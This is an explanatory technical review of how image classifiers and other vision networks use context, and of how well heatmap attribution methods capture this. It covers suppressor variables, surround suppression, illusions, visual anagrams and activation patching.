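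On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR task. It also clearly beat them in the task with random positions, except that edge detectors matched or beat it on smoothed noise. In another XOR test, Gjølbye and colleagues kept the strength of the shapes fixed and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, which is good evidence that correlated backgrounds cause the problem.

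The comparison is still somewhat biased towards PatternLocal. Each method's settings were tuned to bring its maps close to the known answer, which nobody could do for real images. PatternLocal had several settings to tune, while some competitors, such as the plain gradient and DeepLIFT, had none.

They also tested it on scans of healthy brains with three to five artificial lesions, where a convolutional network had to tell round lesions from irregular ones. In *EXACT*, a platform that collects benchmarks of this kind, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) explain that brain tissue outside a lesion can help a network discount the tissue showing through the lesion. PatternLocal and LIME scored groups of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels. The table shows the earth mover's distance and the share of credit outside the lesions, and lower is better for both.

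| | Distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Credit outside, all scores | Credit outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal does worse than integrated gradients and even the edge detector. It has the smallest distance only when the comparison is limited to the highest scores. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this limited comparison more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions. Even then, integrated gradients places less of its credit outside the lesions, though its results vary greatly between images. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

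A different remedy is to change the data before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) transformed small XAI-TRIS images so that their pixels were no longer correlated, then trained new models on the transformed images. With the three best transformations, average explanation scores on smoothed noise came close to those on white noise, but the improvement varied widely between attribution methods.

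The cleaner maps can leave out the background's role, because the transformation can carry out the correction itself. In the patch example, one way to remove the correlation is to predict $x_1$ from $x_2$ and keep only the remainder, which is $z$. A model trained on this remainder needs no other input, so its heatmap assigns no importance to the background. The system as a whole still subtracts the background, in a step that the heatmap doesn't cover.

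PatternLocal has a similar drawback for anyone studying context. In the patch example, its scores are the same whether the background reading is 3 or 0. Input times gradient at least reflected this change in context by scoring the background −3 or 0, but PatternLocal is designed to remove that credit.

### Is the credit an error?

Haufe and colleagues propose that an explanation method should give an input non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer. They argue that people assume such an association when they see a highlighted feature. A doctor who sees age marked as important may conclude that age affects the disease, or may distrust a good model because age is known to be irrelevant. An auditor who sees that a hiring model uses a protected attribute may suspect discrimination when the model is removing that attribute's influence from another input.

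On the opposing view, a feature's importance depends on what the model does. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), for example, uses interventions to establish which features matter. By that standard, the background in the patch example is important, since changing it from 3 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 4. A map that gave it no credit would not show that covering the background could ruin the prediction.

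Both sides are right about the example because they are answering different questions. Editing only the background pixels would change the output, even though those pixels alone do not help to guess the shade. If the light itself changed, the patch and the background would change together and the output would stay the same, which is why Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" the suppressor at all.

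Wilming and colleagues distinguish influence on the model from association with the answer, and they grant that influence can be useful for debugging. Haufe and colleagues say that a developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs to know everything the model uses, while a doctor or regulator needs to know why it uses a particular feature. They object that one number cannot meet both needs. To capture the effect of context on a model, an explanation must give the suppressor a nonzero score.

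The statistical definition also handles combinations of pixels poorly. In the XOR task of XAI-TRIS, each shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Taken strictly, the definition would make every pixel unimportant, including those of the tetrominoes. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting pixels that are linked to the class by construction. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states more generally that measures that assess one variable at a time avoid crediting suppressors but miss information that arises only when variables are combined.

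Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of map, for instance by keeping only the features that both mark as important, but this would delete the suppressor again. Showing the maps side by side would be more useful, because a region that the model uses but that has no link to the answer on its own may be a suppressor. The inputs of an XOR would look the same on these maps, but the interaction between the inputs distinguishes the two cases, because it is zero for the subtraction $x_1 - x_2$ and nonzero for an XOR.

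## Surround suppression in convolutional networks

Cells in the visual cortex also respond to an unchanged patch differently when its background changes. In the primary visual cortex (V1), each cell responds to stimuli in a small part of the visual field, its *centre*. A stimulus in the area around it, the *surround*, evokes no response on its own, but it can change the response to a stimulus in the centre. When it weakens that response, neuroscientists call the effect *surround suppression*. (The suppressor variables of the lighting example are something else, since they can help a model without any interaction.)

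Experimenters usually measure surround suppression with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. Suppression is strongest when the stripes in the surround have the same orientation as those in the centre, even if the cell prefers a different orientation (Obeid and Miller, 2025, *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*).

Suppose a cell's response is 10 to the centre alone, 6 to centre and surround together, and 0 to the surround alone or a blank screen. Then $I = 6 - 10 - 0 + 0 = -4$, so the whole context effect comes from the interaction between centre and surround. Shapley values would give the centre 8 and the surround −2, and occlusion would give them 6 and −4. Both methods correctly give the surround a negative score, though a heatmap of absolute values would again hide the sign.

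In a network, subtraction followed by a rectifier can produce the same four numbers. If a unit computes $\max(0, 10c - 4s)$, with $c$ and $s$ equal to 1 when the stimulus is present, the surround alone gives 0 only because the rectifier replaces −4 with 0. Before rectification, the unit is additive and $I$ is zero. Changing the centre gives better evidence of an interaction. If the surround that suppresses most changes with the centre, the unit is not additive, because in an additive unit that surround is the same for every centre.

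### Gratings in AlexNet and VGG16

Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, repeated the grating experiments on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16. They studied the unit in the middle of each feature map. To find its centre, they tried 12 orientations and 24 stripe widths to identify the grating that excited the unit most, then presented this grating in discs of increasing size. They defined the centre's diameter as the smallest that produced at least 95% of the peak response. The surround was a ring with an inner diameter four pixels larger than the centre's, extending to the edge of the receptive field.

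This boundary between centre and surround is a convention borrowed from neuroscience, as nothing in the network's wiring separates the two. Pan and colleagues kept only units whose centre spanned 30% to 70% of the receptive field and whose responses varied enough to measure. About half the units in the middle and later layers qualified, but few in the earliest layers did. The researchers then measured three tuning curves, which show how a unit's response varies with orientation.

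| Stimulus | What rotated | Average result in trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Centre only | The centre | Highest at the preferred orientation |
| Surround only | The surround | Low and flat |
| Both, with the centre at its preferred orientation | The surround | Lowest when the orientations match |

The last result held in most layers. The exceptions were AlexNet's first layer and VGG16's fourth, where few units qualified. In some VGG16 layers, a surround with a different orientation even raised the response.

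Untrained networks had a flat curve in the third test, so the architecture alone does not produce the effect. Their centre-only curves still had a peak, but Pan and colleagues lined up every unit's highest response at zero degrees before averaging, which creates a peak even from random noise. The informative result is therefore the correlation between the first and third curves, which in trained networks was negative on average in every layer, as it is in V1.

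Many individual units did not fit this pattern. Some had noisy curves and showed little or no effect, and in others the most suppressive orientation did not match the centre's. Some also responded to the surround alone, so finding the interaction in those units requires subtracting the surround's own contribution. The three curves and the response to a blank image provide the four terms needed to do this.

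Pan and colleagues also rotated the centre 15, 30 and 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. From VGG16's sixth layer on, the most suppressive surround orientation rotated with the centre on average. This is the stronger evidence described above, because an additive unit could not behave this way. The effect was weaker in AlexNet, which has only five convolutional layers.

### Why the most suppressive surround can follow the centre

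A small model by Pan and colleagues shows how two layers can produce this behaviour. Units 1 and 2 prefer different patterns. Each responds with 1 to its own pattern in the centre, subtracts 0.8 if that pattern is in the surround, and ignores the other unit's pattern. Unit 3 adds their rectified responses and gives unit 1 more weight. The table shows unit 3's output for weights of 1 and 0.5.

| Centre | Surround | With rectification | Without rectification |
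|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | Blank | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern 1 | Pattern 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pattern 2 | Blank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern 2 | Pattern 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Pattern 2 | Pattern 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without rectification, pattern 1 is always the most suppressive surround because unit 1 has the larger weight. With rectification, a surround can only cancel a response that the centre produces. When pattern 2 is in the centre, unit 1 is at zero and cannot go lower, so a surround of pattern 1 has no effect. The most suppressive surround is therefore the one that matches the centre.

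The model shows that ordinary convolution and rectification are enough to produce surround suppression, but not that VGG16 produces it this way. Pan and colleagues found suppression only after several layers, although two layers are enough in theory. Their tests also ruled out a purely subtractive surround in the trained networks.

Similarity between centre and surround does not fully explain suppression either. In most layers, natural textures suppressed responses less than noise with the same mix of fine and coarse detail did, as happens in V2, the next area of the visual cortex. In V1, suppression also depends on where the surrounding stripes are placed relative to the centre, but the networks hardly showed this effect.

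### Optimizing the centre first and then the surround

Gratings can test only the features that an experimenter thinks to vary. Feature visualization can search over all images, but in its ordinary form it searches for one image that excites the unit as much as possible. Pan and colleagues split the search into two steps:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c\, h(c, s_0), \qquad s^- = \arg\min_s\, h(c^*, s), \qquad s^+ = \arg\max_s\, h(c^*, s)$$

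Here $h$ is the unit's response before rectification and $s_0$ is a grey surround. The first step uses 500 rounds of gradient ascent to find the centre that excites the unit most. The second step keeps that centre fixed and searches for the surround that lowers the response most, $s^-$, or raises it most, $s^+$.

In the small model above, the highest output among the six combinations is 1, which occurs with pattern 1 in the centre and either nothing or pattern 2 in the surround. An ordinary one-step visualization would show one of these two images, but not that adding pattern 1 to the surround would cut the output to 0.2, because a search for high responses excludes suppressive surrounds. Searching for the whole image with the lowest response would not help, because that would change the centre too. The one-step method also cannot show how the best surround changes when the centre is no longer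 the preferred pattern.

In AlexNet and VGG16, the most suppressive surrounds usually resembled the centre in colour, texture or the shape of their lines, while the most exciting surrounds looked different from it. Pan and colleagues correlated the average colours of centre and surround, and found a positive correlation for suppressive surrounds and a negative one for exciting surrounds in every layer. They found the same pattern in most layers when they compared more general features taken from another network, though the result depended on which features they used. The pattern often did not hold when a surround contained object-like shapes or had a particular geometric arrangement.

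They then changed the centre and repeated the second step. In VGG16's later layers, the most suppressive surround tended to take on the new colours when they swapped the centre's red, green and blue channels. When they replaced the whole centre with one preferred by another unit, some units' suppressive surrounds changed to match it. These pictures therefore show that the surround that most suppresses a unit can depend on what is in the centre.

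The pictures also depend on the constraints that keep the search from producing noise. Pan and colleagues required each picture to have the frequencies of a natural image and shifted it slightly at each step. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the model. Pan and colleagues' constraints produced only noise in untrained networks, so they can't be the only source of the matching colours and textures.

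In *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in mouse visual cortex*, Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues (2023) used a similar two-step search and tested the results on real cells. They trained a convolutional network to predict how V1 cells in mice respond to photographs. For each cell, they optimized the centre of an image, then held it fixed and optimized one surround to suppress the response and another to excite it. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice and recorded from the same cells. Of the cells tested, 55.1% responded significantly less when the suppressive surround was added, and 28.4% responded significantly more when the excitatory surround was added. Fewer than 3% changed significantly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

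This is a much harder test than measuring the response of the network that produced the images. But the surrounds looked different from those in AlexNet and VGG16. Excitatory surrounds seemed to continue the pattern in the centre, while suppressive ones disrupted it. The results may not conflict directly, since a surround can share the centre's colours and textures without continuing its lines. Still, we can't assume the most suppressive surround is always the one most like the centre.

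A model can also predict most of a cell's responses well without capturing the role of context. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) modeled macaque V1 in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*. They found that the local region mattered most for the overall fit, while the surround was essential for predicting the strongest responses. For one cell, a model given only the local region correlated better with the recordings but largely missed the peak.

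### Can people use these pictures to predict a response?

A picture that strongly excites a unit is useful as an explanation only if people can learn from it what the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can learn this from ordinary, one-step visualizations. They took photographs that strongly excited units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed in one copy where it reduced the unit's response most and in the other where it reduced the response least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

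Before choosing, most participants saw nine reference images for the unit. Each group of 50 saw a different kind, and one group saw none.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs that strongly excite the unit | 67% |
| A mixture of both | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% |
| None | 60% |

Guessing would give 50%. Feature visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Two simple rules that ignore the unit (keeping the main object visible and covering the area with less contrast) each reached 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only slightly higher than the other participants, so lack of effort or expertise is unlikely to explain the result.

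The square had a fixed size and may have covered the relevant feature only partly, which limits how well anyone could do. The test is also about where the important part of an image is, not how its surroundings change its effect. The two-step pictures might help more if people saw the same centre in two new surrounds and had to predict which surround gives the lower response. Pan and colleagues measured the similarity of centres and surrounds, but did not test whether their pictures help people make such predictions.

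### A network with lateral inhibition built in

AlexNet and VGG16 developed surround suppression through training. Some researchers instead build inhibition into a network. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, for example, reports that inhibitory modules help models of visual neurons learn surround suppression. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) added a fixed rule to classifiers and examined how it changed their heatmaps.

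The rule comes from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In ConwayNet, the neighbourhood is the average $m$ of the eight values around a unit's position in the layer's input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $z$ is the unit's ordinary output, between −1 and 1, the rule without its normalization step is

$$y = [S(m) - B(m)]\,z + S(m) + B(m) - 1$$

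The function $B$ is high when $m$ is near 5/8, and $S$ is high when $m$ is near 3/8. Training cannot change either function. Cohen and Gilmore call this mechanism lateral inhibition, though it can also raise a unit's output. It creates both kinds of context effect by design, because the neighbourhood multiplies $z$ in the first term and adds to the output in the other terms.

They trained a small convolutional network, with and without the rule, on handwritten digits. They used the size of the gradient of the correct digit's logit as a heatmap. They also replaced parts of the images with random noise to measure which pixels the networks relied on.

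| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the heatmap on background at least three pixels from the digit | 1% | 13% |
| Accuracy with noise on that background | 98.2% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy with noise on the digit's pixels | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy with noise on an equal number of background pixels | 96.3% | 67.0% |

In the heatmaps, the network with the rule has little gradient on the distant background, and in the noise tests, noise there hardly affects it. The noise tests do not use gradients, so the two results together are better evidence than the heatmaps alone.

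Cohen and Gilmore warn that a gradient heatmap may reflect sensitivity built into the rule instead of what the network relies on. This happened with their fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Its heatmaps also favoured the digit, but noise on the background reduced its accuracy more (to 79.8%) than noise on the same number of digit pixels (to 85.3%), so it did not rely mainly on the digit. The heatmap almost vanished when they blocked the part of the gradient that passes through the rule's neighbourhood average.

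The convolutional network passed the same check. Its gradient per pixel was about 13 times as large on the digit as off it, and blocking the rule's part of the gradient raised this ratio to about 19. The warning therefore does not undermine the figures of 1% and 98.2%, which come from this network.

Even so, a heatmap concentrated on the digit is weak evidence of what a network has learned, because the gradient was already concentrated there before training. It was about 8 times as large on the digit as elsewhere in the network with the rule, and about 12 times as large in the ordinary network. Training lowered the ordinary network's ratio to about 3.

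Heatmaps can also fail to reflect how well a network resists noise. Cohen and Gilmore tried a simpler change that mixes a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output. With noise over the whole image, these networks reached 87.2% to 90.9% accuracy, close to the 91.7% with the Game of Life rule and well above the 76.4% without either. Yet their heatmaps favoured the digit no more than the ordinary network's did. In a test with bright squares pasted into the image, the largest square received 28.8% of the integrated-gradients credit with the rule and 49.0% without it, but the share of correct answers it changed differed much less, at 17.0% and 21.3%.

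The result may not extend far beyond digits on black backgrounds. Cohen and Gilmore note that coloured backgrounds or inverted contrast can remove or reverse the rule's effect, and the localization was weak in a larger network. The backgrounds in these tests also contained no useful information, so ignoring them was an advantage. A network that ignored an informative background would lose accuracy, but its heatmaps would look just as clean. Cohen has applied for a patent on the method, so independent replication would be especially useful.

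### Contextual illusions

In a contextual illusion, two identical objects look different because of their surroundings. For example, a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. If a network represents the two objects differently, it has a context effect similar to the one in human vision.

Whether a network shows an effect of context can depend on where researchers look for it. Jang and Sinha (2025), in *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, tested networks trained on ImageNet with size illusions. Responses at the object's location varied with its physical size but not with the context. The pattern of responses across many units, however, showed illusion-like effects in deeper layers. These are preliminary results from a conference abstract. If they are confirmed, an explanation of one unit at the object's location could correctly show no effect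 of context even though the layer as a whole has one.

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for colour illusions in networks that remove noise from images, the basis of many image generators. They used 35 images, each with two regions of the same colour that look different to people. For every layer, they measured the difference in average activation between the two regions, then divided the mean difference across images by its standard deviation. Each model's largest value across layers was between 0.57 and 0.98 for the six denoising models and between 0.21 and 0.49 for the classifiers.

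Ranka and Chopra conclude that learning to remove noise matters more than the network's architecture. Their comparison supports this to some extent, because it includes transformers of both kinds, in which any patch can affect any other. But one of five untrained versions of the denoising transformer scored 0.74, slightly more than the trained version's 0.71. With so few images, the highest value among many layers can also be large by chance. The main model's result is more convincing because its peak of 0.66 was in a layer they had chosen in advance.

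In that model, switching off 140 channels that responded differently to the two regions reduced the difference in the next measured layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for random sets of channels. When the channels were chosen without using the image being tested, the typical reduction was 21.8%. The channels therefore affect later processing. But inserting activations from an illusion image while a model reconstructed a version without the illusion did not measurably change the final pixels. A heatmap that explains only the output could therefore be faithful and still miss the difference inside the network.

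It is less clear that the surroundings cause this difference. To test this, Ranka and Chopra rotated each image by 180 degrees and pasted the two original regions back in their original places. If the distant surroundings caused the difference, this change should have shrunk it. In the layer chosen in advance, the difference was 3.24 in the original images and 3.49 in the altered ones, so they conclude that the distant surroundings do not cause it.

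The data are too uncertain to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −3.87 to 2.95, so altering the distant surroundings could have removed about 90% of the original difference or more than doubled it.

The control also leaves the nearby surroundings unchanged. The pasted regions are rectangles that include some of the background next to each object, and Ranka and Chopra acknowledge that this nearby background usually causes the illusion. Because the rectangles include background, the two regions do not contain identical pixels, and part of the difference in activation may come from that background. A better test would cut out each object along its outline, keep its pixels and position fixed, and change only the background around it.

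## The same image patches arranged as two different objects

Cutting a picture into pieces and rearranging them is another way to change what surrounds a group of pixels. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of images in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network that only detects which pieces are present would give both images the same label, so a network has to use the arrangement to label both correctly.

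### Painting two animals at once

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. To make an anagram, the researchers chose a random reordering of a 4 × 4 grid of pieces, and the program then repeated three operations:

1. Estimate the noise in the current image, using a prompt for a wolf.
2. Reorder the pieces, estimate the noise in the result using a prompt for an elephant, and move the pieces of that estimate back to their original places.
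3. Add the two estimates and use the sum to remove some of the noise.

If $z$ is the noisy image, $\Pi$ the reordering and $\epsilon(z, y)$ the model's estimate of the noise given a prompt for animal $y$, the combined estimate is

$$\epsilon(z, y_1) + \Pi^{-1}\,\epsilon(\Pi z,\, y_2)$$

Each step therefore makes the image a little more like a wolf in one order and a little more like an elephant in the other. All the prompts ask for black paint on a grey background, so colour reveals little about which object is shown.

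The nine animals form 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two different animals. The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs in which a network labels both images correctly. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%, and giving both images in every pair the same label would score zero.

The two images in a pair differ slightly in content when they reach a network. Doshi and colleagues crop each image from 256 to 224 pixels across, which trims 16 pixels from the outer side of every piece at the edge. A piece at the edge of the wolf image and in the middle of the elephant image therefore loses a strip only in the wolf image.

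### Which networks recognize both animals

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table shows some of the scores, with the number of pairs each one corresponds to.

| Network | Training | Score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images matched with text | 77.78% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.11% | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.61% | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.67% | 12 |
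| BagNet33 | Labelled images | 5.5% | 4 |
| BagNet9 | Labelled images | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet17 | Labelled images | 1.38% | 1 |

The best networks scored nearly as high as human participants, who saw each image for three quarters of a second. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't explain the differences between networks. SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16 have similar architectures and ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. Training methods that make networks favour shape over texture, such as repainting the training images in random styles, barely raised the score.

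If a network labels both images in a pair correctly, that is strong evidence that it used the arrangement. A failure is harder to interpret because the network may be bad at recognizing animals in black paint. A network that labelled half the images correctly, independently of one another, would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs, which is close to ViT-B/16's result. SigLIP may also have an advantage because it chooses a label by comparing the image with text prompts, while the supervised networks use classifiers trained on photographs. The gap between SigLIP and the supervised networks is too large to dismiss, but some of it could reflect familiarity with paintings.

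Solving an anagram also doesn't require any interaction between the pieces. A network could store a template for each animal and award points to each piece according to where it is:

$$f = \sum_i g(\text{piece}_i,\ \text{position}_i)$$

Moving the pieces changes the total, even though no piece affects what another contributes. To find out whether one piece changes how the network processes another, we have to look inside the network.

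### Cues at the borders between pieces

Rearranging the pieces creates new borders, and a network might recognize the animal from small details there, such as an ear that appears only when two pieces meet. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, which resemble ResNet-50 but have units with receptive fields of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels and average the evidence from all these windows. Apart from the effects of cropping, a window inside a piece contains the same pixels in both images, so a BagNet can distinguish the images only by using windows that cross a border. BagNet33 reaches 61% accuracy on ImageNet but solved only four anagrams.

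This is good evidence that small details at the borders are not enough. It does not rule out a network that follows an outline across many borders, which a BagNet cannot do. According to *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026), transformers seem to have some of the machinery needed to follow an outline this way. Each transformer layer runs several attention operations, called *heads*, in parallel. Tartaglini and Lepori took images of a single coloured blob, moved one patch of its outline step by step out of alignment, and measured how much attention that patch received from the neighbouring patches on the outline. As a control, they rotated the same patch so that its edge no longer met its neighbours' edges.

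In all the models studied, some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended more to the patch when the outline was continuous. The patch's pixels were the same apart from the rotation, so the difference came from how the patch fitted its neighbours. Switching off five such heads often made it harder to tell from the network's activations which patches belonged to the same blob, and the effect was larger for intact blobs than for scrambled ones.

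A network could therefore use the borders to solve anagrams without relying on any single one. Switching off these heads while the network labels anagrams would show how much it depends on continuous outlines.

### Restricting which patches can exchange information

DINOv2-B/14 divides an anagram into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, which are much smaller than the anagram's 16 pieces. A further vector, the *class token*, collects information from the patches and summarizes the image for the classifier. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one part of the network at a time. Each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps along the rows and columns in the "attend inside" condition, and only to patches farther away in the "attend outside" condition. The class token could still attend to everything.

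Letting patches attend only inside changed the class token substantially and sharply reduced the anagram score, especially in the middle layers. Letting them attend only outside had little or no effect. Because the class token kept its full view of the image, these effects must have come through the patches' own activations. DINOv2 therefore relies on activations that distant patches have already changed, rather than just collecting separate evidence from each patch at the end. The effect was weaker in the supervised ViT-B/16.

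The two conditions also differ, though, in how many patches each patch can attend to. A radius of two leaves at most 13 of the 256 patches, while the opposite condition leaves at least 243. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the number of patches rather than their distance. A fairer test would compare 13 nearby patches with 13 distant ones.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how vision-language models compare two images, includes controls of this kind. Blocking attention from the second image to the first in a small set of heads lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 24.2 points in InternVL3.5-8B. Blocking the same heads' attention within the second image had a much smaller effect. The study also spread attention to the first image evenly across its patches, or shuffled it among them, while keeping the total constant. This separates the effect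 of where attention goes from the effect of how much there is.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that early layers process patches locally, middle layers reinterpret them in context, and late layers collect the results. The evidence for the middle layers is good, but the small effect in late layers is partly a result of how the test works. The class token can read a layer's updated patch values only in the next layer. Restricting the patches in the last layer therefore cannot change the class token, however much context they exchange there.

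### From shared pieces to shared categories

To study networks without attention, Doshi and colleagues compared whole-image activations for three kinds of image pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind:

- the same pieces showing different animals
- different pieces showing different animals
- different pieces showing the same animal

In EVA-CLIP G/14, which also scored 77.78% on the anagrams, images with the same pieces were the most similar in the early layers. Just past the middle of the network, images of the same animal started to become more similar, and by the end, sharing pieces had no effect on how similar two images were. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces were the most similar in every layer.

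Across all the networks, the score correlated at 0.80 with how strongly the animal affected similarity in the last layer, and at −0.70 with the effect of shared pieces. These correlations are partly expected, since a network that labels the animals correctly needs to represent them differently by the last layer. The changes from layer to layer are more informative, but they still describe the whole image, so they do not show whether the activations of individual pieces changed or the network combined unchanged descriptions of the pieces in a new way.

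Researchers could use the anagrams to answer this more directly. A random reordering of 16 pieces leaves one piece in place on average. Away from the edge, such a piece keeps its pixels and position while everything around it changes, so comparing its activations in the two images, layer by layer, would test for a context effect.

Doshi and colleagues also computed integrated gradients maps for DINOv2-B/14, then moved the pieces of one image's map to their places in the other image. The rearranged map did not match the other image's own map, so the pieces received different credit in the two arrangements. But a piece can receive different credit because of its position alone, as in the template model. And if one map explains the label "wolf" and the other "elephant", they should differ anyway. The paper presents these maps as examples and does not score them. It provides good evidence that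 the network's computation depends on context, but does not test whether the heatmaps describe that dependence correctly.

### Copying a patch's activations into a blank image

Attribution methods for transformers have started to use internal activations directly. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, argue that pasting a patch's pixels into a blank image ignores what the patch gained from its surroundings. Their method, CAAP, pastes its activations instead:

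1. Run the network on the image and on a white image, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Choose a patch and its eight neighbours. In the run on the white image, replace the activations at those nine positions with the ones from the real image, from the first layer to two thirds of the way through the network.
3. Recompute the class token, which now receives information from nine real patches and many blank ones. After the last replaced layer, let the nine patches update normally as well.
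4. Read the score for the class of interest and assign it to the patch in the middle.
5. Repeat for every patch to make a heatmap.

*Activation patching* is the general technique of replacing activations from one run with those from another. CAAP uses it to test whether a small area can support the label on its own, much as the search for sufficient patch sets does with pixels.

The choice of two thirds is a compromise. Izadi and colleagues found that object patches attend increasingly to other patches of the same object up to the middle layers, and increasingly to the background after that. Copying later layers would mix more of the background into each score. Replacing the white image with a black, grey or noisy one hardly affected the deletion and insertion scores.

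Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on samples of 500 images per dataset. The table shows their main ImageNet results for four large transformers. The first three columns of scores show the insertion score minus the deletion score. The last three show results from the *pointing game*, which measures the percentage of images in which the brightest point of the heatmap falls on the object. "Pasted pixels" is a simple comparison in which they pasted the same 3 × 3 block of patches into a blank image as pixels.

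| | CAAP | Best of ten | Pasted pixels | CAAP, pointing | Best of ten, pointing | Pasted pixels, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 13.9 | 73.4 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 74.2 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 31.2 | 82.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 |

CAAP does best in six of the eight comparisons. But pasting pixels also matches or beats the best of the ten established methods in five, so CAAP's lead may come more from testing a small block in isolation than from using activations. This is easy to miss in the paper because it lists differences of only 10.6 to 22.2 for pasted pixels. Those figures do not agree with the separate insertion and deletion scores printed beside them. The table above is calculated from the separate scores.

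The usual problems with deletion and insertion tests apply here too, as do the problems with the pointing game, which checks a heatmap against the object's location. Izadi and colleagues also chose the two-thirds cut-off partly because it did well on the deletion and insertion tests.

### Credit for information from other patches

Izadi and colleagues say it is an advantage that the copied activations "already encode interactions between patches". It is also a serious problem for a heatmap, because by the middle of the network a patch's activations can contain information from anywhere in the image, and CAAP attributes all of it to that patch.

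To see what can go wrong, suppose three networks each have one position for the region $c$ and one for the surround $s$. Both inputs equal 2, and the blank value is 0. We copy the activation at one position into a blank run and read the output.

| What the network computes | CAAP score of $c$ | CAAP score of $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c \times s$, computed at the region's position | 4 | 0 |
| $c \times s$, computed in the class token | 0 | 0 |
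| $c + s$, computed at the region's position | 4 | 0 |

The first two networks have the same output for every input but get different maps, because the scores depend on where the multiplication happens. In the first and third, the region gets all the credit although the surround matters just as much. Occlusion would score the region and the surround equally in each network.

Comparing two maps helps less here than it did with integrated gradients. If $s$ rises to 3, the region's CAAP score rises from 4 to 6 in the first network and from 4 to 5 in the third. The third network is additive, so the region's own contribution has not changed, and its score rises only because its position holds more information about the surround.

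Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that such transfers happen in a trained transformer. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles, which they aligned with the patch grid so that an object's pixels were the same in different images. They then compared an image of two objects with a copy that had one object removed. When they copied the remaining object's middle-layer activations from the first image into the second, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. The object's pixels were the same in both images, so its activations must have contained information about the other object.

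The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, though the transferred count was often wrong. In one case, copying a rectangle from an image with three objects into one with only the rectangle produced an answer of 2. This happened in layers that overlap with the ones CAAP copies. Counting puts unusually strong pressure on a network to spread information about the whole image, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary classifiers.

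Huang and Chang also trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the count from the activations. In the middle layers, the objects' activations affected the answer even though the probes could barely predict the count from them. In the last layers, the probes predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the objects' activations no longer changed the answer. A probe's success or failure at finding information about the surroundings in a patch therefore does not prove whether the network uses that information.

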